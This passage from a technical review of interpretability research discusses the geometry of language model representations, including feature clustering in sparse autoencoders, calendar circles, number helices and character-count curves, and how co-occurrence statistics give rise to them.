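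The simplices themselves are weak evidence, because almost any handful of vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions will form one. Any three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, and any four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in a plane. The training task can also favour simplices. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) describes earlier work on networks trained to sort inputs into classes, in which the classes converge to the corners of a simplex in the final layer. Later work treated next-token prediction as a kind of classification and found a similar structure.

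The right angles between levels of a hierarchy are more informative, and Nava and Wyart argue that word statistics can explain them. They used WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy from general to specific. For each pair of words, they measured how much more often the two occur near each other than they would by chance. On average, this excess fell roughly exponentially with the number of steps between the words in the hierarchy. In their organism example, each step multiplied it by about 0.29.

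The vectors of word2vec follow from the leading eigenvectors of a table of word co-occurrences. For a symmetric tree of words, Nava and Wyart prove that the first eigenvector depends only on a word's level in the hierarchy. Later eigenvectors separate the broadest branches, such as plants and animals, and then finer ones, such as birds and fish. They tested this on small trees of 15 words sampled from WordNet, using both word2vec and the output vectors of Gemma 2B, which the model uses to score each possible next token. In both cases, the leading eigenvectors of the Gram matrices matched the predictions much better than they did after the words were shuffled.

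Their co-occurrence model also reproduced the right angles that Park and colleagues found, although nothing in it is specific to hierarchy. The difference between the child and parent vectors was nearly perpendicular to the parent vector for true pairs, but far from perpendicular when they substituted a random parent.

However, the way researchers estimate the vectors may produce part of this result. They estimate the vector for a concept from the words below it in the hierarchy, so "animal" draws partly on the words for birds. Suppose that the parent's vector is simply the average of two children's vectors, a and b, which have the same length. Then the difference between the first child and the parent is (a − b)/2, and

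⟨(a − b)/2, (a + b)/2⟩ = (‖a‖² − ‖b‖²)/4 = 0

The angle is exactly 90° even if the two children are unrelated. In the co-occurrence model for organisms, individual word vectors do not have this property. The cosine between the difference and the parent is about −0.6, so the near-right angles depend on estimating each concept from several words.

Substituting a random parent does not test for this effect, because the random parent is not estimated from the child's words. A better control would build artificial categories from random words and re-estimate all their vectors.

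### Four explanations

Prieto and colleagues attribute the clusters in both Anthropic studies, like those in BOWS, to overlap that helps reconstruct features that are active together. If they are right, features that are often active on the same token should be close together, and should be harder to read when their neighbours are absent. Features that exclude each other should be perpendicular or point in opposite directions.

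Bricken and colleagues emphasise how features affect the model's output. A feature that responds to full stops should make the model predict a space followed by a capital letter. If the model has several features for full stops in different contexts, those features will need to affect its neurons in similar ways, so their directions will be similar. Bricken and colleagues think real models have denser and more structured superposition than the toy models because features are both highly correlated and similar in their effects. The toy models had no counterpart to this similarity in effects.

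Overlap between features does less harm when their effects are similar, but similarity alone doesn't make the overlap helpful. Suppose one feature responds to full stops in news and another to full stops in fiction. Each raises the scores of capitalised words by 2 when its value is 1, and their directions have an overlap of 0.2. When only the news feature is active, with a value of 1, the network's reading of the fiction feature is 0.2, which adds another 0.4 to the same scores. Slightly smaller weights would correct this. If the second feature had promoted Korean characters instead, the false reading would have raised the scores of the wrong words. In both cases, the reading of the second feature is wrong by 0.2, and the overlap provides no information about whether that feature is present. If a network must have some overlap, it performs best when the overlap is between features whose false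 readings do the least harm, so clusters could form even if overlap never improves a reading.

Features can also be close because concepts form hierarchies. Suppose "bird" and "fish" each consist of a shared "animal" component of length 1 plus a component of their own, also of length 1, and that all these components are perpendicular. Then "bird" and "fish" have a cosine of 1/2. If they shared two such components instead of one, the cosine would be 2/3. So if this explanation is right, cosines should rise with the number of levels two concepts share.

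Whether a cluster shows interference depends on which features we list. If we list "bird" and "fish", their directions overlap, so reading one also picks up the other. But we could instead list three features: "animal", the component specific to birds, and the component specific to fish. These three directions are all perpendicular, so there is no interference between them, even though the activations are the same.

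Finally, the dictionary itself may create the cluster. Shi and colleagues note that a sparse autoencoder can score well on standard evaluations while splitting one of the network's features into several. Training for sparsity can also produce clusters, as the hierarchy example shows. Suppose every animal in the data is either a bird or a fish. A dictionary with separate directions for "animal" and the two distinguishing components needs two active features for each input, with coefficients that sum to 2. If the dictionary instead has one direction for "bird" and one for "fish", each input needs only one active feature, with a coefficient of √2 (about 1.41). Both Anthropic studies penalised the sum of the coefficients, which favours the second dictionary. Its two directions have a cosine of 1/2, even though the components they combine are all perpendicular.

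Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes a related problem, in which several dictionary directions together represent a single curved surface.

### Telling the explanations apart

These explanations are hard to separate because most related features are similar in several ways at once. Pairs of features that are active together but have different effects can help separate them, as can pairs that have similar effects but are rarely active together.

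| Explanation | Often active together, different effects | Rarely active together, similar effects |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap helps reconstruction | Close | Perpendicular or opposite |
| Similar effects make overlap cheap | No reason to be close | Close |
| Concepts share a parent | Close if they share a category | Close if they share a category |
| The dictionary made near-copies | No reason to be close | Close if split from one feature |

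The neighbours of the Golden Gate Bridge feature look like the first kind of pair. A passage about San Francisco might mention both the bridge and the 1906 earthquake, but different words usually follow each. The neighbours of "inner conflict" look more like the second kind, since few passages concern both a breakup and a logical inconsistency. But these are selected examples, and the list does not include how often the features were active together.

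Languages provide better evidence that co-activation does not fully explain clustering. *When Language Representations Interact* found that similar languages lie closer together, even though most passages are in one language and the features for German and Dutch, for example, should rarely be active on the same token. If clusters formed only because overlap helped reconstruction, these features should lie apart. Related languages share vocabulary and grammar, which gives them similar effects on the output, and they also belong to the same language family. Passages that mix languages might also contribute, if they tend to mix related ones.

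Near-copies don't explain all of the clustering either. Nava and Wyart worked directly with word vectors, without a dictionary, and still found that related words were arranged by meaning. The features near the Golden Gate Bridge feature are also too different to be copies of one feature. Near-copies could still account for much of the clustering in large dictionaries. To test this, one could merge all the features that come from a single feature in a smaller dictionary, then measure the clustering again.

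Nava and Wyart's results support a role for co-occurrence, but they do not show that overlap makes any feature easier to read. Word2vec is not trained to reconstruct which words are present, so it can place two words close together because they appear in similar text, even if neither helps recover the other.

Bricken and colleagues compared features from two models trained with different random seeds, which provides some evidence on whether features that activate together also have similar effects. Features that were active on the same tokens also tended to help predict the same next tokens. Some of this agreement is automatic, because their measure of a feature's contribution to a prediction multiplies its activation by its effect on the next token's score. Agreement was much lower when they compared only the effects on scores. For the two models' Arabic features, the correlation was 0.91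 for activations and 0.23 for these effects. The researchers suggest that many of the differences involve tokens that the model considered implausible. A test of the similar-effects explanation would need to give little weight to such tokens.

They also trained a dictionary on a copy of their model with randomly shuffled weights. They could make little sense of the features it found, apart from those for single tokens, so training must create structure that the text alone does not supply. This control tested whether the features could be interpreted, but we could also use it to study clustering by measuring how closely the cosines between features follow their co-activation in the shuffled model. Any relationship that remained would arise because similar inputs produce similar activations, not because the model had learned to use the overlap.

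The most direct analysis of a trained model would predict the cosine between two feature directions from both how often the features are active on the same token and how similar their effects are. It would first merge near-copies, then compare features of similar frequency. If co-activation still predicted the cosine between features with equally similar effects, that would support the account of Prieto and colleagues, but only as an explanation of where the directions lie.

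To test whether overlap helps, researchers need to change it. They could take tokens on which two neighbouring features are both active and remove what one contributes to the reading of the other. As a control, they could remove contributions of the same size from unrelated features. If the overlap helps, removing it should reduce the accuracy of the reading and worsen the model's predictions more than the control does. If the overlap merely does little harm, removing it should make little difference, or even improve the reading slightly. The experiment would have to use the directions along which later layers read the features, which can differ from the dictionary directions.

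## Which circles and curves have been found in language models, and do the models use them?

In language models, features for the days of the week lie in order around a circle, and features for numbers and for positions in a line of text lie along curves. Researchers who report such shapes may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that the shape is visible when activations are projected onto a plane. Another is that a probe can decode the quantity, such as the day, from the activations. The strongest is that the model uses the shape, so that moving an activation to another position on it changes the output to match the new position. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a similar scale, where a successful probe supports only a weak claim and a strong claim requires an intervention and a measured change in behaviour.

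An early paper, *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024), showed that linear probes can decode longitude, latitude and time from a language model's activations. Plotting places at their decoded coordinates produces a map, which is what the probe is trained to do. With thousands of weights, the probe could fit almost any coordinates for a few hundred places, so it must be tested on places left out of its training. Even if it passes, the map shows only that the activations contain the coordinates, and the model might still answer questions about geography without using them.

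### When is a circle a single feature?

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that some features need more than one dimension. They allow a feature's value to be a list of numbers, such as a point in a plane. They call a feature reducible if it is only a combination of simpler ones, which they test by rotating and shifting its coordinates. The coordinates may then split into statistically independent parts, as in the paper's example of latitude and longitude. The feature is also reducible if it is a mixture, in which some of the data lie in a lower-dimensional space, such as a line, and the rest lie outside it. Dog breeds along separate axes form a mixture because only one breed is present at a time.

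Points spread evenly around a circle can't be split in either way. Their coordinates, cos θ and sin θ, are uncorrelated but not independent, because their squares always sum to 1. For example, if the cosine is 1, the sine must be 0. Rotating the axes doesn't make the coordinates independent, since a rotated circle is the same circle. Also, no line contains more than two of the circle's points.

Real activations never fit such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The separability index is the least information, in bits, that one coordinate gives about the other under any rotation. The mixture index is the largest share of the data that falls in a narrow band around a single line. An irreducible synthetic feature scored 2.68 bits, with 18% of its points in the band, and a reducible one scored 0.37 bits, with 64%. The days of the week in GPT-2 scored between them, at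 0.95 bits and 47.5%.

The days score less well partly because they form clumps rather than a full circle. The definition, taken literally, would count seven exact points as a mixture, since a line through two of them contains two-sevenths of the data and misses the rest. It therefore matters whether anything lies between the clumps. In Mistral 7B, the activation for a day shifts towards the previous day when the text says "very early" on that day, and towards the next day for "very late". Words for winter fall between December and January. These intermediate positions make it more plausible that the model represents a continuous quantity.

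### Searching for circles

Engels and colleagues looked for multi-dimensional features in the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders. Two dictionary directions can span a circle's plane, but most points on the circle then need both to be active. The sparsity penalty is lower when many directions are spread around the circle, each covering a small part of it. Neighbouring directions then have a high cosine similarity, so clustering should put all the directions around the circle in one group. For each group, the researchers rebuilt the activations using only its directions, then examined the principal components of the result.

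Researchers sorted about 25,000 directions from layer 7 of GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters and inspected about half of the clusters by eye. They found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components. The first component tracked how strongly the feature was active, which also set the radius of the circle, so the shape is closer to a cone. In Mistral 7B, they found circles only for days and months.

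Engels and colleagues ranked all 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by a combination of the two scores, and the days came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. The scores can pick out the known circles, but several clusters without an obvious meaning scored just as well. Engels and colleagues do not know whether these are features that nobody has interpreted yet.

The order of the points is good evidence that the shapes are real. If we ignore rotation and reflection, seven points can be arranged around a circle in 360 orders, and twelve points in nearly 20 million. Choosing the components that show a circle most clearly could make an irregular arrangement look rounder, but it is very unlikely to put twelve months in the right order.

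### Moving a day around the circle

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as what day is two days from Monday or what month is four months from January. The table shows how many questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | Weekdays (49 questions) | Months (144 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

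Random guessing would get about 7 of the day problems and 12 of the month problems right, so GPT-2 cannot do the arithmetic even though it has the circles. Finding a circle in a model therefore doesn't guarantee that the model can use it for a task that seems to call for one.

The intervention on the two larger models had three steps:

1. Take the activations at the word for the day or month, reduce them to their top five principal components, and fit a linear probe that maps each one to its place on a circle.
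2. For a given question, replace the two coordinates in the probe's plane with those of another day or month.
3. Replace the rest of the activation with its average over all the questions, and let the model finish its answer.

If the question is about two days from Monday, replacing Monday's position with Thursday's should change the model's answer from Wednesday to Saturday. The researchers tried every alternative day and month, which took 294 weekday interventions and 1,584 month interventions per model at each layer. A logit is the score that the model gives a possible next token. The researchers took the original answer's logit and subtracted the logit of the answer that fits the new position, so a negative difference means that the new answer scored higher.

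In early layers, the intervention worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the average difference for weekdays was −2.58, which corresponds to odds of about 13 to 1 in favour of the new answer. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token of the question.

Fitting a probe to a circle could make the evidence look stronger than it is, because a probe with five weights for each coordinate can place seven points almost anywhere. Engels and colleagues therefore repeated the weekday test with the plane they had found by clustering the dictionary. The difference at layer 8 was a little smaller (−2.01), but this plane carried over better to other layers. At layer 6, it gave a difference of −2.32, while the probe fitted to layer 8 had no effect (0.03).

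The circle intervention usually did better than replacing the top five principal components, but the comparison is not quite fair. The five-component test left the rest of the activation in place, which could still indicate the original day. The circle test removed everything outside the circle's plane, because other directions may carry the same information. This shows that the plane is enough to determine which day the model uses, but not how much the model relies on the plane when the other directions are intact.

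Engels and colleagues also moved the activation to positions inside and outside the circle, using 21 distances from the centre and 100 angles. They conclude from Mistral's answers that it uses the angle to determine the day. But a model that only recognises seven directions, one for each day, would give much the same answers. If it scores each day by the inner product of the activation with that day's direction, the day nearest in angle always scores highest, at any distance from the centre. The experiments therefore support the claim that position on the circle affects the answer, but they don't show whether the model does arithmetic by moving around the circle.

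### Does the model add by rotating?

Moving two days ahead is a rotation of about 103° around the weekday circle. Small transformers trained only on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, compute with angles like this. A language model might do the same with days and months.

It could instead convert the month to a number and use ordinary addition. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that language models arrange numbers along a helix, which combines circular coordinates with an axis along which the number increases. On a circle with period T, the number n has the angle 360° × n/T. With T = 10, 4 and 14 have the same angle, so the circle records the last digit. With T = 2, it records whether the number is odd or even. Adding two numbers means adding their angles on every circle.

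In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested the two possibilities in Llama-3.1-8B, which is closely related to one of the models Engels and colleagues used. They again found calendar circles at the word for the day or month. At the last token, however, layer 18 combines the month with the number of months to add, and probes could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

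Their most telling experiment transfers activations between calendar questions and plain sums. Six months after August corresponds to 6 + 8 = 14, which the model then has to convert to February. If the model adds by rotating around a circle with period 12, 14 and 2 are the same position, whereas ordinary addition keeps them distinct. The researchers moved the part of the activation that carries the result from a month question into a sum. In over 60% of cases, the model gave the predicted number, such as 14, or that number plus 100. It also gave different numbers for results of 9 and 21, even though both correspond to September. Transfers in the other direction worked too. An activation from "6 + 8" made the model answer February.

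The researchers traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's feed-forward neurons. Setting them to zero cut the model's accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other feed-forward neurons in the layer to zero only reduced it to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Removing only the two that track odd and even numbers shifted probability towards neighbouring months, as we would expect if they helped to separate adjacent numbers.

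Moving the activation to a new angle on these number circles also changed the answers as predicted for sums, months, weekdays and hours, which supports the claim that the model uses the circles. However, the researchers had to make the radius ten times larger than normal, and they suggest that the circles alone may not fully override the rest of the computation.

Feucht and colleagues did not repeat the intervention by Engels and colleagues, which changed the day or month that goes into the calculation, so their result is not a failed replication. Both results make sense if later layers get the input month from the calendar circle, the model uses number circles for the addition, and it then converts the sum back to a month. But the newer result weakens the earlier conclusion that the calendar circles are the basic unit of computation in these tasks, at least for Llama-3.1-8B. Feucht and colleagues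 do not assume that other models work the same way.

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tested whether making the number circles more regular would improve the same model's answers. When adding up to 95 months, the model was right 36.3% of the time. The researchers then trained it to move its internal number representations towards perfect circles, without training it on the answers, and accuracy rose to 73.3%. Ordinary training on the answers gave 71.9%.

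A further test complicates this evidence for the circles. When Todd and colleagues copied only the improved circular coordinates into the original model, accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying a random subspace of the same size had equally little effect, but copying the 16 directions that training had changed the most recovered most of the improvement. Training towards the circles must therefore have changed something else that the model needed. Feucht and colleagues' results suggest one possible reason. Even on month questions that the model got wrong, it had computed the correct sum in 63% of their transfers, so many of its errors seem to occur when it converts the sum to a month, and a cleaner representation of the numbers would do little to fix those.

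### Position in a line of text

Days, months and numbers appear in the text as words or digits. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied a quantity that the model has to work out, the number of characters since the last line break. Many documents limit each line to a fixed number of characters. To predict the line breaks in these documents, a model must count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the line width, and judge whether the next word will fit. Its input is tokens, which are not labelled with their lengths.

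Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, using text with line widths from 15 to 150 characters. After the first layers, a linear probe recovered the character count with an R² of 0.985. The average activations for each count from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, with 95% of their variance in six dimensions. In the first three components, the curve looks like a helix. A linear probe can still recover the count because a curve can rise steadily in one direction while bending in others.

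Two interventions tested whether the model uses the curve. In the first, the researchers removed the curve's subspace and, as a control, random subspaces of the same size. Removing the curve's subspace raised the loss substantially only when the next token was a line break. The second used a prompt with a limit of 50 characters, 42 of them already used, so the next word, "aluminum", did not fit. The researchers subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count, which should lead the model to write the word if the new count leaves enough room. Making this change only within the curve's six-dimensional subspace was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. This test used a single prompt, so it is weak evidence of how precisely the method works in general.

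According to the analysis, the model also uses the curve to estimate how much space is left on the line. Certain attention heads, components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, compare the count with the line width. Both quantities lie on curves, but the cosine between points on the two curves is at most about 0.25. Inside one of these heads, a linear map rotates the curves so that each count lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. The head then responds strongly when the line is nearly full. Several heads, each with a different offset between count and width, together give a finer estimate of the remaining space.

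Gurnee and colleagues used this mechanism to predict an error. Some of the heads that usually attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in a record of code changes. Inserting "@@" into ordinary text, while keeping the line the same length, drew the heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the model's prediction of the next one. Most of the 180 two-character insertions tested had only a moderate effect, and those that drew away more attention tended to disrupt the prediction more.

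For line position, there is evidence that the representation forms a curve, that position can be decoded from it and that the model uses it, along with an account of how later computations read it. Todd and colleagues also found a low-dimensional helix for character counts in Llama-3.1-8B. Training the model's representation of these counts towards an ideal helix reduced the average error in the position of line breaks from 13.5 characters to 7.3, while ordinary training reduced it to 4.6.

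### Why use a curve?

Giving each of 150 counts its own dimension would make them easy to tell apart but would use 150 dimensions. If all the counts shared a single dimension, neighbouring counts would be very close together unless the largest had enormous values. According to Gurnee and colleagues, a curve in a few dimensions is a compromise. Because it bends, it can fit more length into the same region, which leaves more space between neighbouring counts.

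A simplified calculation, which is not from the paper, shows the size of the effect. It assumes that no activation is longer than 1. The options below are a straight line from 0 to 1, a plain circle, and two closed curves that combine a constant with waves repeating up to two or three times per circuit. In the last row, each value has its own dimension.

| Arrangement of 150 values | Dimensions | Distance between neighbours | Lowest cosine between two values |
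|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 0.007 | 1 |
| Circle | 2 | 0.042 | −1 |
| Curve with two waves | 5 | 0.059 | −0.25 |
| Curve with three waves | 7 | 0.084 | −0.23 |
| Separate dimensions | 150 | 1.41 | 0 |

Adding dimensions moves neighbours further apart, so the model can distinguish them despite more noise, but it also makes the similarity between values ripple with distance. On the curve with two waves, the cosine between two values falls from 1 to 0 when they are 72° apart around the loop, continues down to about −0.25, then rises to 0.2 for values on opposite sides. Claude's count vectors show the same kind of pattern. Vectors for neighbouring counts are similar, those for counts further apart overlap negatively, and those for counts even further apart overlap positively.

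Gurnee and colleagues showed that such ripples appear when we use PCA to compress vectors that are similar only to their neighbours. They also appear in a simulation of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, in which each point attracts its near neighbours and repels the rest.

The distant overlaps are interference in the usual sense, and Gurnee and colleagues think the model tolerates them because the softmax, which turns attention scores into weights, gives little weight to the smaller scores. Overlap between neighbours, by contrast, lets a few directions cover the whole curve. The researchers found ten dictionary features for the character count, each active over a range of positions, with about two active at a time. Blending two or three neighbours closely approximates any of the 150 positions.

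A curve also allows computations that a single dimension does not. The attention heads match a count to a slightly larger width by rotating the curve with a linear map. In one dimension, a linear map can only stretch or flip the count, so multiplying the result by the width would give a number that grows with both instead of peaking near the end of the line.

### Do circles contradict the linear representation hypothesis?

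Engels and colleagues divide the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. The first is that the model's state is a sum of sparse features, and the second is that each feature lies along a line. They accept only the first. In their version, each feature has a small subspace instead of a single direction, and the subspaces of different features are nearly perpendicular.

A circle fits the formula h ≈ Σᵢ fᵢwᵢ. If u and v are perpendicular directions in the circle's plane, the circle contributes (cos θ)u + (sin θ)v to the activation, which is a sum of two one-dimensional terms. Engels and colleagues agree that their features are linear in this sense, but they object that the cosine and sine are not meaningful units on their own, since neither is enough to identify the day.

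Prieto and colleagues point to the months in their word autoencoder, where compressing ordinary one-dimensional features produced a circle. They call such features presence-coding, because each marks the presence of something, such as a month. A value-coding feature instead gives a number when read linearly, such as the cosine of an angle. A circle made of value-coding features is also compatible with the hypothesis, because we can read the cosine and sine linearly.

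The example does not show whether the circles in Mistral or GPT-2 also consist of separate features for each day or month. The interventions do not show this either, because they changed both coordinates together, and a model could recognise seven separate days from positions in the same plane.

The intermediate positions in Mistral are suggestive but ambiguous. An activation halfway between Sunday and Monday might represent a time between the two days or a blend of two separate features. A blend would lie on the straight line between the two days, about 10% closer to the centre than either day. For two neighbouring months, the difference would be only about 3%. Such differences would be hard to measure because the radius also varies with how strongly the feature is active.

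Line position is harder to explain in terms of separate features that occur together. A line cannot be both 42 and 43 characters long, so features for exact counts would never be active together, yet their directions are very similar. However, the ten broader features that Gurnee and colleagues found can overlap in when they are active. The researchers regard these features and the continuous curve as two descriptions of the same representation, and prefer the curve for this task because it makes the computation simpler to explain.

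The strong form of the hypothesis could still be false if it requires every meaningful unit to be a single direction. Researchers could test this for months by looking for activations that represent two opposite months at once, such as January and July, which a single angle could not do. If each month has its own direction, the two contributions should nearly cancel in the circle's plane, but both months should still be detectable along other directions.

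## Do the circles come from text statistics or from the task?

Interventions can show that a model uses a circle, but not why training produced one. The circle might come from the text, where the names of nearby months tend to appear together, or from the task, because the model has to compute something that is easy to do with angles. There are examples of both in small models.

### A circle from a table of word counts

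Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circle of months from counts of which words appear near each other. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that a pair of nearby words consists of words i and j, and let Pᵢ be the overall probability of word i. If two words were unrelated, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. The paper measures the departure from this with a table M:

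Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

An entry is 0 for two words that occur together as often as chance predicts, about 0.67 for two that do so twice that often, and −2 for two that never do.

Word2vec's vectors encode the leading eigenvectors of M, because training makes their inner products approximately match the table. A word's coordinate along each component is its entry in the eigenvector, multiplied by the square root of the eigenvalue's size. If the vectors have enough dimensions, the inner products of the twelve month vectors match the months' own 12-by-12 block of the table, so that block determines how the months are arranged. The circle then follows in four steps:

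1. Suppose that the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the interval between them, so the entry for January and March equals the one for June and August. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry.
2. Each row of the block is then the row above it, shifted by one place, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. This makes the block a circulant matrix.
3. Take a wave that completes n cycles a year, with the value cos(2πnj/12) for month j. Multiplying the block by this wave replaces each month's value with a weighted sum of the values around it, using the same weights for every month. The result is the same wave multiplied by a constant, so the wave is an eigenvector.
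4. The matching sine wave is also an eigenvector, with the same eigenvalue. For n = 1, plotting the cosine against the sine places the months in order around a circle.

A different decay of co-occurrence with time would give the same eigenvectors but change their sizes. In Wikipedia, the decay for months is close to exponential. Karkada and colleagues rescale the year to a length of 2 and use exp(−Δ/s) for two dates separated by Δ, adding terms for the same dates in earlier and later years. For many evenly spaced dates, the squared amplitude of the wave with n cycles is

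aₙ² = 2s / (1 + s²kₙ²), where kₙ = πn

At s = 1, each term falls by a factor of about 2.7 every six months. The squared amplitude is 0.184 for n = 1 and 0.049 for n = 2, so the first pair of components has about 3.7 times the variance of the second. With only twelve months, the paper's exact formula gives a ratio of about 3.5. The first pair then accounts for 61% of the variance, the second for 17% and the third for 9%.

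The first pair has the largest variance for any s, but the gap between it and the second pair shrinks when the correlations span less of the year. At s = 0.2, the first pair has only 1.8 times the variance of the second. A clear circle therefore requires months to be correlated over a fairly long interval.

The second pair explains why the circle isn't flat. A point that moves up and down twice while going once around a circle traces the rim of a saddle. Karkada and colleagues show this shape in a three-dimensional plot titled "Calendar Pringles". In Prieto and colleagues' word autoencoder, the months also rise and fall along a third component.

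Years do not wrap around, so their waves do not have to complete a whole number of cycles. The first component rises over most of the range of years, and the second separates the middle years from those at both ends. Together they form an open loop, like a horseshoe. Faster waves add ripples to the loop, like those in the curve for position in a line of text.

### How well does the prediction fit?

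Karkada and colleagues counted co-occurrences in 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 25,000 words. They estimated s from these counts, then compared the predicted curves with the word vectors and with activations in the language model Gemma 2 2B. The months formed a circle in both, and the years from 1700 to 2020 formed a curve. They also treated each calendar date as a single word, and the 365 dates traced the predicted waves.

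The theory predicted the shapes and relative sizes of the waves, but usually not their absolute scale. The simple version assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, but about half of the real table's eigenvalues are negative. The exponential curve also misses the diagonal entries, which record how often a month appears near itself. Adding a constant to the diagonal keeps the waves in the same order but changes the ratios between them, so the figure of 3.7 comes from the idealised curve, not from a measurement.

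Some of the mismatches have identifiable causes. "May" is out of place among the word vectors because it is also a verb, so the researchers left it out when they computed the components. In Gemma, "May" is also out of place when the prompt is the word alone, but it moves towards the circle over successive layers when the prompt mentions months. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers at length. Gemma's activations are also similar for years that end in the same digits, because it processes numbers one digit at a time.

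The fit is looser for the 48 contiguous US states. The researchers assumed that co-occurrence decays with distance, chose the decay rate by eye, and found the eigenvectors numerically. As predicted, the main components of the word vectors and of two neural models varied slowly across the map. But for Gemma, they first discarded the largest component, which mostly separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the rest.

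The theory also explains why a linear probe can recover a coordinate from such vectors. A steadily rising quantity is a sum of sine waves of increasing frequency, and each additional component supplies another wave, which lowers the probe's error. Probes trained on half of the years from 1900 to 2020 could decode the other half from the Wikipedia vectors, which encode only which words appear near each other.

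Unlike the explanation based on helpful interference, this one does not require a shortage of dimensions. Prieto and colleagues' autoencoder is trained to reproduce its input, so as its layer widens, the month directions become perpendicular and the circle fades. Word2vec is trained to make its inner products match M, so the circle remains even if there are as many dimensions as words. A circle of word vectors is therefore not evidence that overlap helps a network reconstruct the months.

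### Erasing the months' co-occurrences

If the months' co-occurrences with each other were the only cause of the circle, erasing them should destroy it. The abstract of Karkada and colleagues' paper describes removing every sentence in which two months co-occur. In the experiment, they instead edited the co-occurrence table, setting Pᵢⱼ to PᵢPⱼ for every pair of months so that the months' block of M became zero. Deleting the sentences would have been a different test, because it would have made months co-occur less often than chance and changed the counts for other words.

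The researchers then computed vectors with 1,000 dimensions for all 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the inner products of their vectors closely matched the entries the researchers had erased. In the simple version of the theory, vectors with as many dimensions as words would have reproduced the zeros that replaced those entries. Vectors with 1,000 dimensions can keep only the strongest patterns in the table, and the seasonal pattern involves far more than twelve words.

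The proposed explanation is a latent variable, here the time of year, which influences the text without appearing in it directly. "Ski" appears more often in text about winter, and "beach" in text about summer. Suppose that each seasonal word has a peak time tᵢ and appears with probability Pᵢ(1 + g(t − tᵢ)) at time t, where g describes how its frequency rises and falls over the year, and that words occur independently once we know the time of year. Averaging over the year then gives a co-occurrence that depends only on the interval between two words' peaks. This is the translation symmetry that the first derivation assumed, and here it follows from the words' shared dependence on the time of year.

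For example, suppose every seasonal word is 80% more common than average at its peak and 80% less common six months later, following a cosine in between. Two words with the same peak then occur together 32% more often than chance, two that peak three months apart exactly as often as chance, and two that peak six months apart 32% less often than chance.

Using the approximation Mᵢⱼ ≈ 0.32 cos(angle between peaks), with 1,000 such words spread evenly over the year, the once-a-year wave has an eigenvalue of about 160. Erasing the months' block changes the table by a matrix whose largest eigenvalue is only about 1.9. Each month's position depends on its co-occurrences with all 1,000 words, and the erasure removes twelve of these.

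Karkada and colleagues checked that the order of the months came from seasonal words. With the months' block still set to zero, a table containing only the months and ten strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order. The number words "one" to "seventeen" did not recover it. Adding more words to the table reduced the error, and seasonal words reduced it faster than random ones.

### What do distances along the curve mean?

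Points can be in the right order around a circle even if the distances between them mean little. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) defines a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between any two of them, such as the number of days between two dates. The theory assumes that each value maps to its own point in activation space, scaled to length 1, and that this mapping is continuous in both directions. Dates must then form a closed loop, and years must form an open curve.

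A second assumption is that the cosine similarity between the vectors for two nearby values a distance r apart equals g(r²), where g is a smooth function that decreases from 1. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2(1 − cosine), which is approximately −2g′(0)r² when r is small. Each small step along the curve is therefore the same multiple of the step between the values, so the total length along the curve is proportional to the distance between values, however much the curve bends.

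Modell and colleagues tested this on years in GPT-2, using activations that Engels and colleagues had extracted. The years were almost perfectly in order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were further apart than earlier ones. They then replaced each year with log(2019 − year), because GPT-2 came out in 2019. On this scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is about 4.6 times as long as the one from 1900 to 1910. Distances along the curve correlated at 0.99 with distances between the rescaled years. However, they introduced the logarithm after the ordinary scale had failed, so this close fit is not an independent test.

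An OpenAI text-embedding model did better on calendar dates, with a correlation of 0.97 on the ordinary calendar. Its colour embeddings followed the order of the colour wheel, but there was weaker evidence that the distances between them matched those on the wheel.

The stretched spacing in GPT-2 does not fit strict translation symmetry, under which any two years a decade apart would be equally similar. Text statistics might still explain the spacing if writers distinguish recent years more sharply, but neither paper tests this.

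The two papers also differ on why curves bend. Modell and colleagues suggest that bending helps later layers, because a linear map can read more functions of a value when the value occupies more dimensions. For example, if a point has coordinates 1, z and z², scaled to length 1, a linear map can read any quadratic function of z, up to that scaling. But word2vec's curves also ripple, and it has no later layers that could benefit. Ripples in a language model therefore do not by themselves show that the model uses them.

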